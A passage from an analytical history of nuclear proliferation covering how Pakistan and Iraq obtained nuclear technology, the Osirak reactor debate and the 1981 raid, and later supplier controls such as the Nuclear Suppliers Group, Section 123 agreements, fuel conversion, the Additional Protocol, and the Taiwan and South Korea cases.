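The weapon design and highly enriched uranium that Pakistan got from China were military assistance, so they are not evidence of whether peaceful and military assistance can be kept apart. China also provided centrifuge equipment, according to NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Overview*. The exchange went in both directions. The National Security Archive's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) summarizes an account in which Khan briefed Chinese officials on the stolen technology in Beijing in September 1976. Pakistan later helped China build an enrichment plant, and China provided uranium hexafluoride.

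Chinese help makes it harder to measure the effect of everything else. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that by early summer 1981 State Department analysts thought Pakistan was "probably capable of producing a workable device" but did not expect Kahuta to produce enough material for a test before 1983. On that estimate, a lack of bomb material was holding Pakistan back more than design was. But the design skill could have come from Pakistan's own scientists, China or both.

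### Whether Pakistan needed the civilian help

Pakistan's leaders wanted a bomb so badly that refusing them reactors would probably not have changed their minds. Bhutto said in 1965 that Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" to get one if India did, and Zia accepted the loss of American aid. Neither the American research reactor nor KANUPP made material for the first weapons, and Chashma never opened. Refusing to supply all three would not have kept Khan out of his job in Amsterdam.

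Khan's career strengthens this argument. He studied metallurgy in Europe as an ordinary student and worked for a private company. His laboratory operated mostly apart from the Atomic Energy Commission, where people trained through official assistance would probably have worked. He tried to recruit dozens of scientists abroad for a "project of national importance", including Aziz Khan, a Pakistani engineer in Canada, to whom he wrote in 1978 and 1979. To keep such people out of the program, Western countries would have had to restrict university places and ordinary jobs, which is a much larger step than refusing to sell a reactor.

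Stolen drawings were not enough to build a plant. Khan's papers lacked some of the features that Dutch engineers had designed to stop centrifuges from vibrating until they crashed, and his team had to work these out for itself. Pakistan also had to mine and process uranium and design an explosive device. The Atomic Energy Commission oversaw the uranium work and had set up a group to work on a weapon by March 1974. A country without trained people could not have used the drawings, even if it had every one in Almelo. Dalyell told the House of Commons that the physics of a nuclear explosion was widely known, but not the shortcut by which a poor country with little industry could build a bomb.

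CIA analysts did not know about the centrifuges in 1978, so their study that year gives a rough idea of what Pakistan's trained people could have done alone. They described the country's technical skills as "rudimentary", thought that even a crude reprocessing plant could take five years, and expected Pakistan to remain without a bomb "perhaps for the next decade or longer". Kahuta was operating six years later. The comparison is imperfect, since the analysts were considering plutonium and underestimated how much Zia wanted a weapon, but it suggests that the stolen designs and purchased parts saved Pakistan more time than its official training had.

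Both sides are partly right. Pakistan needed trained people, and civilian assistance was one of several sources of them. It could probably have found enough through universities and emigration, perhaps with some delay that nobody has measured. Replacing the centrifuge designs would have been much harder. Fuhrmann's finding that training raises the risk of proliferation fits Pakistan, but access to one company's documents explains more of the Pakistani case than training abroad does.

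Pakistan's experience also supports part of Montgomery's argument about tacit knowledge. About nine years passed between Khan's return and the start of operations at Kahuta, and his team spent some of that time solving problems that the Dutch had already solved. The missing knowledge slowed Pakistan down but didn't stop it. Suppliers could withhold parts while Khan's team still needed them, but they mostly began trying after the main purchases. In January 1979 American intelligence officers judged that Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical "designs, plans, and technical expertise", and that export controls could now only "marginally complicate" the project. The best chance to contain the know-how probably came in 1975, when Khan was still in the Netherlands and Dutch officials suspected him of spying.

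## Iraq: safeguarded reactors and the limits of inspection

Iraq accepted stricter controls than India or Pakistan did. As an NPT member it was under full-scope safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited its research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In August 1990 Iraq's leaders still ordered their scientists to build a bomb from imported reactor fuel, some of which inspectors had been counting for a decade.

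Scholars and former inspectors still disagree about whether inspection can stop a treaty member that wants a weapon. They argue mostly about a French-built reactor that Israel destroyed before it operated, but the covert program Iraq ran afterward is at least as informative.

### What Iraq bought abroad

The Soviet Union agreed in 1959 to build Iraq a two-megawatt research reactor, according to *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment available from the National Security Archive. A reactor that small makes very little plutonium. In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a much larger gas-graphite reactor. The political scientist Dan Reiter writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that it would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year.

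France refused to supply that reactor and in 1975 agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor of its Osiris type instead. This type sits in a pool of ordinary water and is used to test how materials withstand radiation. The French called the reactor Osirak, the Iraqis called it Tammuz-1, and it came with a much smaller reactor, Tammuz-2. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* describes the reactor that Iraq gave up as a heavy-water type, but either design would have suited a weapons program far better than Osirak. Reiter takes the refusal as a sign that France did not want Iraq to have a bomb.

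French officials had reason to worry. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", whatever its declared purpose. But Iraq was also a long-term source of oil and a lucrative market for civilian and military goods, and a less dangerous reactor let France keep Iraq as a customer.

Under contracts signed in 1976 and 1978, Italy sold Iraq a laboratory for making reactor fuel and a radiochemistry laboratory with hot cells, which are shielded compartments for handling highly radioactive material. Hot cells have ordinary uses, such as preparing medical isotopes, but chemists can also separate plutonium in them. *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), a National Security Archive history reprinted by Shafaq News, reports that the Carter administration thought these sales could help Iraq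 make plutonium for weapons and had trouble getting answers about them from the Italian government. The laboratories come closer to sensitive assistance than the reactor does, though they could handle only small quantities.

### Fuel that could go into a bomb

Osirak's fuel was uranium enriched to 93 percent. Such fuel produces almost no plutonium, but it is already bomb material when it leaves the factory. In an October 1979 estimate, published by the National Security Archive, American intelligence agencies considered four ways Iraq might obtain material for a weapon. They thought only two, acquiring material from another country and diverting the French fuel, had any hope of success before the mid-to-late 1980s. They also thought that even if France sent just one load of fuel for each reactor, by 1981 Iraq might have a bomb that an aircraft could carry, though 1983 or 1984 was more likely.

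French engineers had developed an alternative fuel called Caramel, whose enrichment they eventually reduced to 7 percent. It could run the reactor but not serve as the core of a bomb. In the late 1970s France tried to change the contract to supply Caramel instead. Iraq refused, and France gave way, largely because Caramel was not yet commercially available. About 12 kilograms of HEU arrived in Iraq in June 1980.

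France took other precautions, some of them without telling Iraq. In July 1980 a French official, insisting on absolute secrecy, told American diplomats in Paris that France irradiated the fuel before shipping it, according to declassified cables reported in *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's* (Daragahi, 2021). Irradiated fuel is dangerous to handle, which makes it much harder to use in a weapon. France also planned to allow only one load of fuel at a time and to keep its own people at the reactor. Because Iraq did not know about the irradiation, France could not describe it publicly, so it did little to reassure anyone else. It is unclear whether France told Israel.

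By December 1981, six months after Israel bombed the reactor, France had decided that any replacement would run on Caramel. Talks were slow that month because the Iraqis seemed unsure which site and fuel they wanted, according to a British telegram from Baghdad summarized in NonPro Archive's *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023). Some experts have speculated that the raid hardened the French position. Reiter finds no solid evidence for this and notes that François Mitterrand, who favored tighter export controls, had become president in May 1981, before the raid. France might also have insisted on Caramel anyway once it could deliver it.

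Caramel, a lower-enriched fuel, would have removed only one of the dangers. The CIA noted in 1983 that lower enrichment would stop Iraq from using fresh fuel in a bomb, but that Iraq could still make plutonium in the reactor.

### One kilogram a year or eight

To make plutonium in Osirak, Iraq would have had to add natural or depleted uranium to the reactor, because the fuel produced very little. Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made in a year differ by a factor of eight. The last column of the table uses the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium for one bomb.

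| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France (unofficial) | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |

The Iraqi scientists made their estimate in the second half of 1979 and meant it as a maximum, according to David Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997). Albright, a physicist, took part in the inspections of Iraq in the 1990s.

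Some of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about how openly Iraq would cheat. The CIA reached its figure of 1 kilogram by assuming that Iraq would use only the vacant positions in the core and run the reactor constantly at full power. If Iraq also surrounded the core with a blanket of uranium, the same analysts thought it might make as much as 10 kilograms, which is more than the Israeli estimate. Hans Gruemm, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department, gave a similar upper limit of one or two bombs' worth a year in *Safeguards and Tamuz* (December 1981). He added that this would require obvious changes to the reactor and several loads of French fuel a year. India's CIRUS, a reactor of about the same power, could make about one bomb's worth a year from its ordinary fuel without any changes.

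Other estimates fall well outside the table's range. Jeremy Tamsett, who has defended the Israeli raid, estimated that Osirak could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, which Reiter considers much too high. Shortly after the raid, the Congressional Research Service calculated that Iraq would probably have needed ten to thirty years to make enough for one bomb, even if it evaded every inspection. The reactor's maximum output mattered less than how much plutonium Iraq could make before someone noticed and France stopped sending fuel.

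### Whether anyone would have noticed

Reiter argues that Iraq could not have made a bomb's worth of plutonium in Osirak without outsiders noticing. French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports, and the contract let them stay until 1989. The IAEA planned to visit as often as every two weeks once the reactor was running and to install cameras to cover the time between visits. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of an open pool. It would also have used up fuel unusually fast. France, the only supplier, would have seen the orders and could have responded by cutting off the fuel.

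CIA analysts also strongly believed that Iraq would find it very difficult to use the most productive method of producing plutonium, building a blanket around the reactor core, without the IAEA or the French detecting it.

Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, told a congressional committee in June 1981 that the inspections would not have worked. According to an abstract of *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, published that October, Soviet and Hungarian nationals had carried out every inspection in Iraq since 1976. The inspectors had to give notice, had limited authority and could not enter many of the places where Iraq might take material. Richter thought inspections were essential and wanted governments to remove some of these constraints. Other critics added that Iraq could make plutonium between visits or invent a reason to keep inspectors out. Iraq had kept them out for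 a few months after Iranian aircraft bombed Tuwaitha in September 1980.

Gruemm replied that Richter had never inspected Iraq and had ignored both the visible changes and the extra fuel that plutonium production would require. He said Iraq's other laboratories would have come under safeguards as soon as they held nuclear material. During the 1980 gap in inspections, some French technicians stayed and could still reach the fuel. Inspectors returned in January 1981, worked at night because of the wartime blackout, and accounted for all of the fuel.

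Gruemm was defending his own department, and the fortnightly visits and cameras he described were still only planned and depended on Iraq's consent. Inspectors were visiting two or three times a year, because the 12 kilograms of French fuel was less than the amount for which the agency required frequent checks. Gruemm said that Iraq had indicated it would accept any arrangement that did not single it out, and other countries had accepted similar ones.

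Later evidence partly supports Richter. In July 1991 Iraq admitted that its chemists had separated plutonium in the hot cells at Tuwaitha, using material they had irradiated in the Soviet reactor, which inspectors had been visiting for years. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists digest of inspection reports, puts the total at about five grams. Iraq could evidently hide a laboratory experiment from inspectors. But a bomb needs well over a thousand times as much plutonium, and at Osirak Iraq would also have had to hide its production from the French staff.

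Iraqi scientists' accounts do not settle whether Iraq could have secretly made plutonium at Osirak. Imad Khadduri, who worked in the program, called the idea "delusional". Khidhir Hamza, another physicist, wrote with Albright in 1998 that Iraq had believed it could evade the inspections, but said in 2003 that cheating with that reactor was difficult. Several people who knew the program have questioned Hamza's reliability. On balance, Reiter has the stronger argument about Osirak, provided that French staff remained there and the French government was willing to lose a customer. After 1989, Iraq would no longer have been obliged to keep the French staff.

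### What the Israeli strike changed

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel had already tried to persuade France to cancel the sale and had sabotaged the reactor's core in a French warehouse. When Israel's security cabinet met in October 1980, the deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence were among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin insisted on the attack.

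The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid in Resolution 487 as a "serious threat to the entire safeguards regime" (London Review of Books, 1991). The IAEA's director general told the agency's board much the same. A country outside the treaty had looked at the inspectors' findings and decided not to rely on them.

Many people later regarded the raid as a success. The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq's program by as much as fifteen years. However, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), using new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that the attack triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, Iraq was nevertheless close to being able to build a bomb.

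The change in scale supports her argument. She describes Iraq's pursuit of a weapon before the raid as "directionless and disorganized". Saddam Hussein had imprisoned the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar. In September 1981 he brought Jafar back to the program, which Jafar eventually ran, and late that year Iraq formally decided to enrich uranium. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The State Department's intelligence bureau had already written in August 1981 that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in nuclear weapons.

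The claim that Iraq had no weapons program before the raid may be slightly overstated. Iraqi scientists were already studying enrichment, and Hamza says that Saddam ordered them in December 1979 to build a bomb. Jafar told inspectors that the enrichment program could not have gone ahead without the attack, but as an Iraqi official speaking after the Gulf War, he had an obvious reason to blame Israel. Even if Saddam gave that order, the effort had little money or organization behind it and was far smaller than the later program, which employed thousands of people.

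Tamsett argues that the raid on Osirak must have worked, since Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, and that it forced Iraq to give up plutonium for uranium enrichment, which proved too hard. Reiter answers that Iraq would have had no bomb by then even without the raid, because the French would have cut off Osirak's fuel before it yielded one and Iraq had not finished designing a weapon. These views are partly compatible, since the raid could have lengthened Iraq's technical route to a bomb while making its government more determined to build one.

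The raid also ended much of France's influence. Before it, Iraq's best chance of getting bomb material was a reactor with French staff, French fuel and regular inspections. Afterward, Iraq sought that material at sites no foreigner visited, using equipment from many suppliers.

### Where the covert program got its technology

Iraq tried to replace Osirak. When talks with France broke down in 1984 or 1985, it began planning its own heavy-water reactor, fuelled with natural uranium. It modelled the design on Canada's NRX, which Canada had copied for India as CIRUS. The project never got beyond studies, and Iraq dropped it in 1988 for lack of resources, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996).

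Iraq spent most of the money on uranium. It worked on at least five enrichment methods and spent more than $1 billion on them, Albright estimates. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort heavier atoms from lighter ones. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned it as inefficient and declassified much of the technology, so Iraqi scientists could read about it in published literature. Foreign intelligence agencies paid little attention to the method because they did not expect anyone to revive it.

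Iraq imported much of what it needed. A Yugoslav company contracted in 1987 to build the first electromagnetic plant. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne 1992), written by the leader of one of the inspection teams, reports that sellers in Brazil, Niger and Portugal provided part of the nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported to the IAEA.

Centrifuges were a smaller effort until 1988, when a German company already helping Iraq make missiles introduced it to centrifuge specialists. Two of them gave Iraq about 160 secret technical reports, many describing early machines from Urenco, the company whose designs Khan had taken to Pakistan. In 1989 about twenty Iraqis also took courses at a German firm that built equipment for Urenco. The firm did not know why they had come, and cancelled further courses in 1990 after the West German government became suspicious.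 As in Pakistan, the most valuable centrifuge knowledge came from people in a civilian industry rather than an official aid agreement.

Official cooperation also supplied the program with trained people. An article for the Middle East Policy Council reports that France and Italy together hosted about 400 Iraqi trainees, and Hamza says nearly all the program's later leaders had trained abroad. Jafar had studied in England and spent four years at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. This fits Fuhrmann's argument that training raises the risk of proliferation, although many of these people, like Khan, were simply students or employees at foreign institutions.

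All this help produced less than Iraq had hoped. By the Gulf War the electromagnetic program had made about 1.3 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and almost no HEU, and Iraq had one working centrifuge. The IAEA judged that Iraq could not have built a bomb from its own HEU before late 1992.

Outsiders knew very little of this at the time. In June 1983, almost two years after Iraq decided to enrich uranium, the CIA saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program". Its analysts correctly expected that Iraq could not produce bomb material before the 1990s, but they thought Iraq would depend on a foreign reactor to do so. In January 1985 the CIA paper *Iraq's Nuclear Program* still reported no firm evidence of Iraq's weapons goals.

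The IAEA was no better informed. Its inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year and saw the areas Iraq had declared, which made up little more than a quarter of the site. Governments later tried to correct this dependence on a country's own declarations with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

### The crash program of 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, when its enrichment plants were still years from producing enough material for a bomb. In mid-August the leadership ordered scientists to take the safeguarded reactor fuel, recover the highly enriched uranium and build a weapon within six months. Eleven years earlier, American intelligence had identified the French part of that fuel as a quick route to a bomb.

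Sources differ about how much fuel Iraq had and how enriched it was. The Middle East Policy Council's article lists these amounts:

- 11.9 kilograms of lightly irradiated French uranium, enriched to 93 percent
- almost half a kilogram of unused French uranium, also at 93 percent
- almost 14 kilograms of unused Soviet uranium, enriched to 50 percent

IAEA records support the French figures. Inspectors counted about 12.5 kilograms of French HEU in November 1981, and ten years later the IAEA reported 400 grams of unused uranium enriched to 93 percent awaiting removal. Published accounts disagree about the enrichment of the Soviet fuel. The list leaves out more heavily used Soviet fuel.

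On these figures the fuel contained about 18.5 kilograms of U-235:

(12.4 kilograms × 0.93) + (14 kilograms × 0.50) ≈ 18.5 kilograms

Even if the Soviet fuel had been as enriched as the French, the total would have been just under the IAEA's threshold of 25 kilograms. Yet Iraq planned to make at least one weapon from its safeguarded fuel, and possibly two, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*. The heavily used fuel may explain some of the difference. Apart from that, Iraq had enough fuel for its plan even though the stock seemed too small to need frequent inspection visits.

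IAEA inspectors made a routine visit in November 1990 and found nothing missing, because Iraq had not yet taken the fuel. Iraqi officials later told United Nations inspectors that they had intended to divert all of it after that visit and to have the uranium ready for a weapon by April 1991. Inspections took place twice a year, so inspectors would not have discovered the diversion until about May, after the uranium was due to be ready.

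Iraq's project was several months behind schedule when American and allied bombing halted the work in mid-January 1991. Albright reports that Iraq would probably not have finished an explosive device before the summer or the end of the year, and that a warhead small enough for its missiles would have taken much longer. Besides recovering and enriching the uranium, Iraq still had to solve some problems of weapon design. Given these delays, an inspection in May would probably have revealed the missing fuel before Iraq had a bomb, provided that Iraq let the inspectors in.

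Iraq seems to have improvised the plan. The IAEA concluded in 1996 that the crash program was separate from Iraq's long-term effort, partly because Iraq began adapting a missile for it only in August or September 1990. For the previous ten years, Iraq had left the French fuel alone while secretly spending heavily on other routes to a bomb. Safeguards may have deterred it from taking the fuel, since doing so would have exposed the rest of the program. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had much less to lose from exposure because it was already under international sanctions and expected a war.

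### Detecting diversion and preventing it

*IAEA Safeguards Assessments* (Gruemm, Parsick and colleagues, 1981) describes safeguards as meant to deter diversion, detect it if it happens, and assure other countries when it has not happened. These purposes do not include physically stopping a government from taking its own fuel.

Gruemm acknowledged this limit in his article on the Israeli raid. He quoted the Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman, who considered safeguards good and reasonable as long as a country respected them, but noted that a member could leave the NPT on three months' notice. Gruemm replied that the main deterrent was what the Security Council would do after a detection, but he wondered whether its punishments were as effective as his inspections. More frequent inspections would not have answered Ne'eman's objection, because the risk of detection does not deter a government that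 has decided to break the treaty openly.

At Osirak, most of the prevention came from France. It limited the amount of fuel in Iraq, made that fuel hazardous to handle, kept staff at the reactor and could refuse further shipments. These measures worked only while France remained involved. After the raid, the Iran-Iraq war kept European engineers from returning, and Iraq no longer had a large French reactor that needed fuel, so a threat to withhold more would have had little effect. But the fuel France had already delivered stayed in Iraq. Its radioactivity would have faded unless Iraq put it back into a reactor, and by 1990 the fuel was only lightly radioactive, so a hurried weapons program could hope to use it.

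Supplying Caramel fuel instead of highly enriched uranium (HEU) would have kept French fuel out of the crash program even without inspections, because Iraq would have had to enrich Caramel a great deal further to use it in a weapon. Taking the HEU back after 1981 would have done the same. Neither step would have affected the Soviet fuel or the covert enrichment plants, so Iraq would still have had a weapons program, though a slower one.

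After the Gulf War the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, including the right to search places Iraq had not declared. They located most of the safeguarded fuel during their first visit in May 1991, with Iraqi help. Finding the covert program took longer and depended on information from foreign intelligence agencies. Inspectors learned of the plan to use the fuel in a bomb only in August 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the program, defected to Jordan. By then Iraq could not have carried it out, because the IAEA had removed the last of the HEU in February 1994.

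## What suppliers changed afterward, and how far it worked

India's 1974 test showed suppliers that they needed to define "peaceful use" when they required a promise of it. The programs in Pakistan and Iraq later exposed weaknesses in export controls and inspection. In the 25 years after the test, supplier governments added bans on all nuclear explosions to their contracts, agreed on common export rules, began replacing bomb-grade fuel in research reactors and gave inspectors access to undeclared sites. These measures mostly worked in countries that accepted them, but worked much less well where a government could refuse them and buy elsewhere.

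### Canada's new terms

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India four days after the test. In December 1974 it announced that customers would have to promise not to use Canadian material, equipment or technology in any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. This removed the ambiguity that India had exploited. The new terms also kept safeguards in place for the life of a plant and extended them to plants that a customer later built with Canadian technology.

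A clause prohibiting nuclear explosions cannot stop a test, but it makes clear that a test breaks the contract. Other exporters adopted similar wording, and no government since has defended a nuclear test as a permitted use of civilian assistance. India itself described its 1998 tests as weapon tests.

India would not accept the new terms. After two years of talks, the Canadian cabinet rejected a draft settlement, and in May 1976 Canada ended the cooperation for good. That December it limited new nuclear cooperation to countries that had ratified the NPT or accepted full-scope safeguards. It also applied its stricter terms to friendly countries, halting uranium shipments to the European Community and Japan for about a year until they agreed.

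The cutoff hurt India less than Canada had hoped, because the Soviet Union replaced much of what Canada had supplied. According to Hungarian diplomatic records described by the National Security Archive, Soviet officials had tried to talk India out of testing but did not criticize it afterward. They valued good relations with India more than punishing it. But they were careful to sell only technology under safeguards, so India did not get another unsafeguarded reactor like CIRUS from them.

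Canada's embargo probably reduced India's electricity supply more than its plutonium production. Indian engineers finished a half-built Canadian power reactor in Rajasthan on their own, years late, and built more from the same design. India had planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but had less than 3,000. CIRUS no longer needed anything from Canada to make plutonium, and in 1985 India started Dhruva, a larger plutonium reactor that its engineers had designed using their experience with CIRUS.

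Canada also lost business because of its strict terms. In 1979 Argentina chose a West German power reactor and a Swiss heavy-water plant over a cheaper Canadian offer, largely because Canada insisted on full-scope safeguards and its competitors did not.

### Common rules for exporters

The main exporters had already tried to stop customers from playing one supplier against another. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the group published guidelines built around a "trigger list" of items, including heavy water, whose export triggers a demand for safeguards. The recipient must also explicitly rule out using them for any nuclear explosive.

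Under the guidelines, exporters were to use restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. If they sold one, safeguards had to cover both the plant and any copies the buyer built, as France had tried to arrange at Chashma. The buyer could not use an enrichment plant to enrich uranium above 20 percent without the supplier's consent.

France and West Germany would not agree to require full-scope safeguards, so in 1978 a country could still buy an inspected reactor while running an uninspected one. The suppliers' group then did not meet for thirteen years. Iraq's covert program changed its members' minds, and in 1992 they made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply to states without nuclear weapons. They also agreed to control dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, such as special steels and the inverters that Pakistan had bought for its centrifuges.

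These controls made such purchases harder in the member countries but pushed buyers toward countries outside the group. A. Q. Khan later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Some of Libya's parts came from a workshop in Malaysia, which was not a member, and passed through Dubai. Export controls alone would not have caught the shipment that American and British intelligence agencies tracked to a German-owned ship in October 2003. Libya gave up its weapons program that December.

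The group now has 48 members, but its guidelines are not legally binding. Each government decides for itself whether to license a sale.

### American law and the fuel for Tarapur

The United States required full-scope safeguards before the other exporters had agreed on them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 made them a condition of significant American nuclear exports to any state without nuclear weapons. It also tightened section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which sets the terms for nuclear cooperation agreements and is the reason American officials call them "123 agreements".

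Section 123 now contains nine conditions, which the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) summarizes. Several would have closed gaps in the CIRUS contracts:

- Safeguards on transferred material and equipment never expire.
- The recipient may not use the transfers for any nuclear explosive or other military purpose.
- The recipient needs American consent to reprocess or enrich material that came from the agreement, including plutonium made in a supplied reactor.
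- If the recipient explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand its goods back.

The right of return is more useful for fuel and heavy water than for a reactor, and useless for training. But under these rules, India would have committed a violation when it extracted plutonium from CIRUS, years before the test, while the suppliers still had time to respond.

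The law's hardest early case was Tarapur, the American-built power station near Bombay. In a 1963 agreement, the United States had promised to supply the station's enriched uranium for thirty years, and India had promised to use no other fuel. Tarapur was under safeguards, but India refused to put all its other nuclear plants under them. It argued that Congress could not change a signed agreement by passing a law. Washington had faced a similar problem with a signed agreement in 1970, when it tried to explain what India's earlier promise about heavy water meant.

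In May 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted unanimously against licensing two fuel shipments to India's Tarapur plant. President Jimmy Carter overruled it, partly because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made him reluctant to alienate India. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block the sale, but the Senate let it proceed by 48 votes to 46. The dispute continued until 1982, when the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. France required safeguards at Tarapur but not elsewhere in India.

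Carter had another reason to keep supplying fuel, which was that Tarapur's used fuel, with its plutonium, was in India. If the United States stopped deliveries, India could say that the agreement had ended and that it was free to reprocess the used fuel. A supplier usually has leverage because it can withhold future deliveries, but the fuel already delivered gave India some leverage too. When the French arrangement ended in 1993, China and then Russia sold India fuel for Tarapur. Russia did so despite objections from most other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

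### Replacing bomb-grade fuel

Suppliers had sent highly enriched uranium to research reactors for decades with few general restrictions. As late as 1973, President Nixon chose to consider foreign requests for large quantities case by case, according to summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*. Officials would consider whether a buyer belonged to the NPT but would not require membership.

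In 1978 the US Department of Energy started a program to redesign research-reactor fuel so that it would stay below 20 percent enrichment. The difficulty is mostly one of space. A research reactor has a small core, and it needs a certain amount of U-235 in that core to work. If enrichment falls from 93 percent to 19.75 percent, each fuel element must hold much more uranium to contain the same amount of U-235:

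93 ÷ 19.75 ≈ 4.7 times as much

In practice it needs slightly more U-235, because the additional U-238 absorbs neutrons. Engineers therefore had to pack uranium more densely into the fuel. The most widely used dense fuel was a uranium-silicon compound, which American regulators approved in 1988. The French Caramel fuel that Iraq turned down was an earlier solution to the same problem.

More than a hundred research reactors and isotope plants have since switched to low-enriched uranium or closed, and more than thirty countries have sent away all their highly enriched uranium. This is probably the most dependable change, because it does not rely on the recipient's good faith. If all of Iraq's reactors had used low-enriched fuel, its crash program of 1990 would have been impossible.

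Switching research reactors from HEU to low-enriched fuel has limits. Low-enriched fuel produces more plutonium than HEU, though usually still a small amount in a research reactor. The switch would have made no difference at CIRUS, which ran on natural uranium. Some operators also resisted it because HEU provides a more intense neutron beam from a compact core. Germany opened a new HEU-fuelled research reactor near Munich in 2004, after years of American objections, and got the uranium from Russia.

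### Access beyond declared sites

Iraq had built its covert enrichment plants while inspectors visited the sites it declared. The IAEA could already ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it seldom did, and North Korea refused one in 1993. The agency's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 to make wider access routine.

A country that adopts the Additional Protocol must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency about its nuclear research, uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and relevant imports, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal enrichment or reprocessing because both leave traces that are very hard to clean up. They can also ask to visit undeclared locations to resolve a question. The Arms Control Association counts 144 states with a protocol in force, plus Euratom,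 the European nuclear agency.

South Korea provides some of the best evidence that the protocol works. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration, the government disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a fifth of a gram of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77 percent, and had separated a little plutonium in 1982. The amounts were far too small for a weapon, but ordinary safeguards had missed the experiments for years. The prospect of wider inspections led the government to disclose them before an inspector had found anything.

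South Korea was cooperative and had little to lose by confessing. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and a determined government can refuse it or stop applying it. Iran agreed to apply it under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in 2021, three years after the United States left the deal. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2009, and the agency now monitors the growth of the country's enrichment plants mainly by satellite.

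### Taiwan and South Korea

In 1969 Canada agreed to sell Taiwan a 40-megawatt research reactor closely related to India's CIRUS and able to make about as much plutonium. It started up in 1973. Taiwan's government had a strong reason to want a bomb, and had begun weapons research in the 1960s, after China's first nuclear test. The institute that ran the reactor worked closely with the military.

The important differences between Taiwan and India were inspection and dependence on the United States. IAEA inspectors had access to Taiwan's reactor and kept visiting even after Taiwan lost its United Nations seat in 1971. Taiwan also relied on the United States for much more than India did, including weapons, protection against China, and the reactors and fuel for its nuclear power program, which by the mid-1980s supplied about half its electricity.

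The United States used this leverage repeatedly. In early 1973 it persuaded Taiwan not to buy a reprocessing plant from a West German company. In 1976, after reports that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing fuel, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to stop all such work. American officials were not satisfied, and in 1977 they made Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing facilities and temporarily shut down the reactor.

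Taiwan resumed work toward a weapon in the 1980s. The United States learned of it largely from Chang Hsien-yi, a CIA informant and deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear institute, who left for America in January 1988. Washington then demanded that Taiwan shut the reactor permanently, and Taiwan did. The United States took back the heavy water and, over several years, received most of the reactor's used fuel, whereas India's suppliers never recovered anything comparable from CIRUS.

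Taiwan's case is strong evidence that supplying a dangerous reactor doesn't have to end in a bomb, but weaker evidence that a supplier can safely take the risk. The reactor ran for about fifteen years, Taiwan broke the spirit of its first promise, and the decisive information came from a spy. Canada, which had sold the reactor, had very little influence after it recognized the government in Beijing in 1970. It was lucky that Taiwan depended heavily on another country that was willing to act.

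In South Korea the United States intervened earlier, before a plant had been built. President Park Chung-hee began looking into nuclear weapons after Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops from the country in 1971. South Korea then ordered a reprocessing plant from SGN, the French company that was also working for Pakistan. After India's test, American officials looked more closely at such purchases and pressed Park to cancel the order.

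The United States and Canada both had leverage over South Korea. It wanted American loans for its next power reactor and needed American troops to deter North Korea. Canada was selling it a power reactor and made ratification of the NPT a condition of the sale. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975 and gave up its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant in January 1976. France had little reason to object, because South Korea had withdrawn from the deal.

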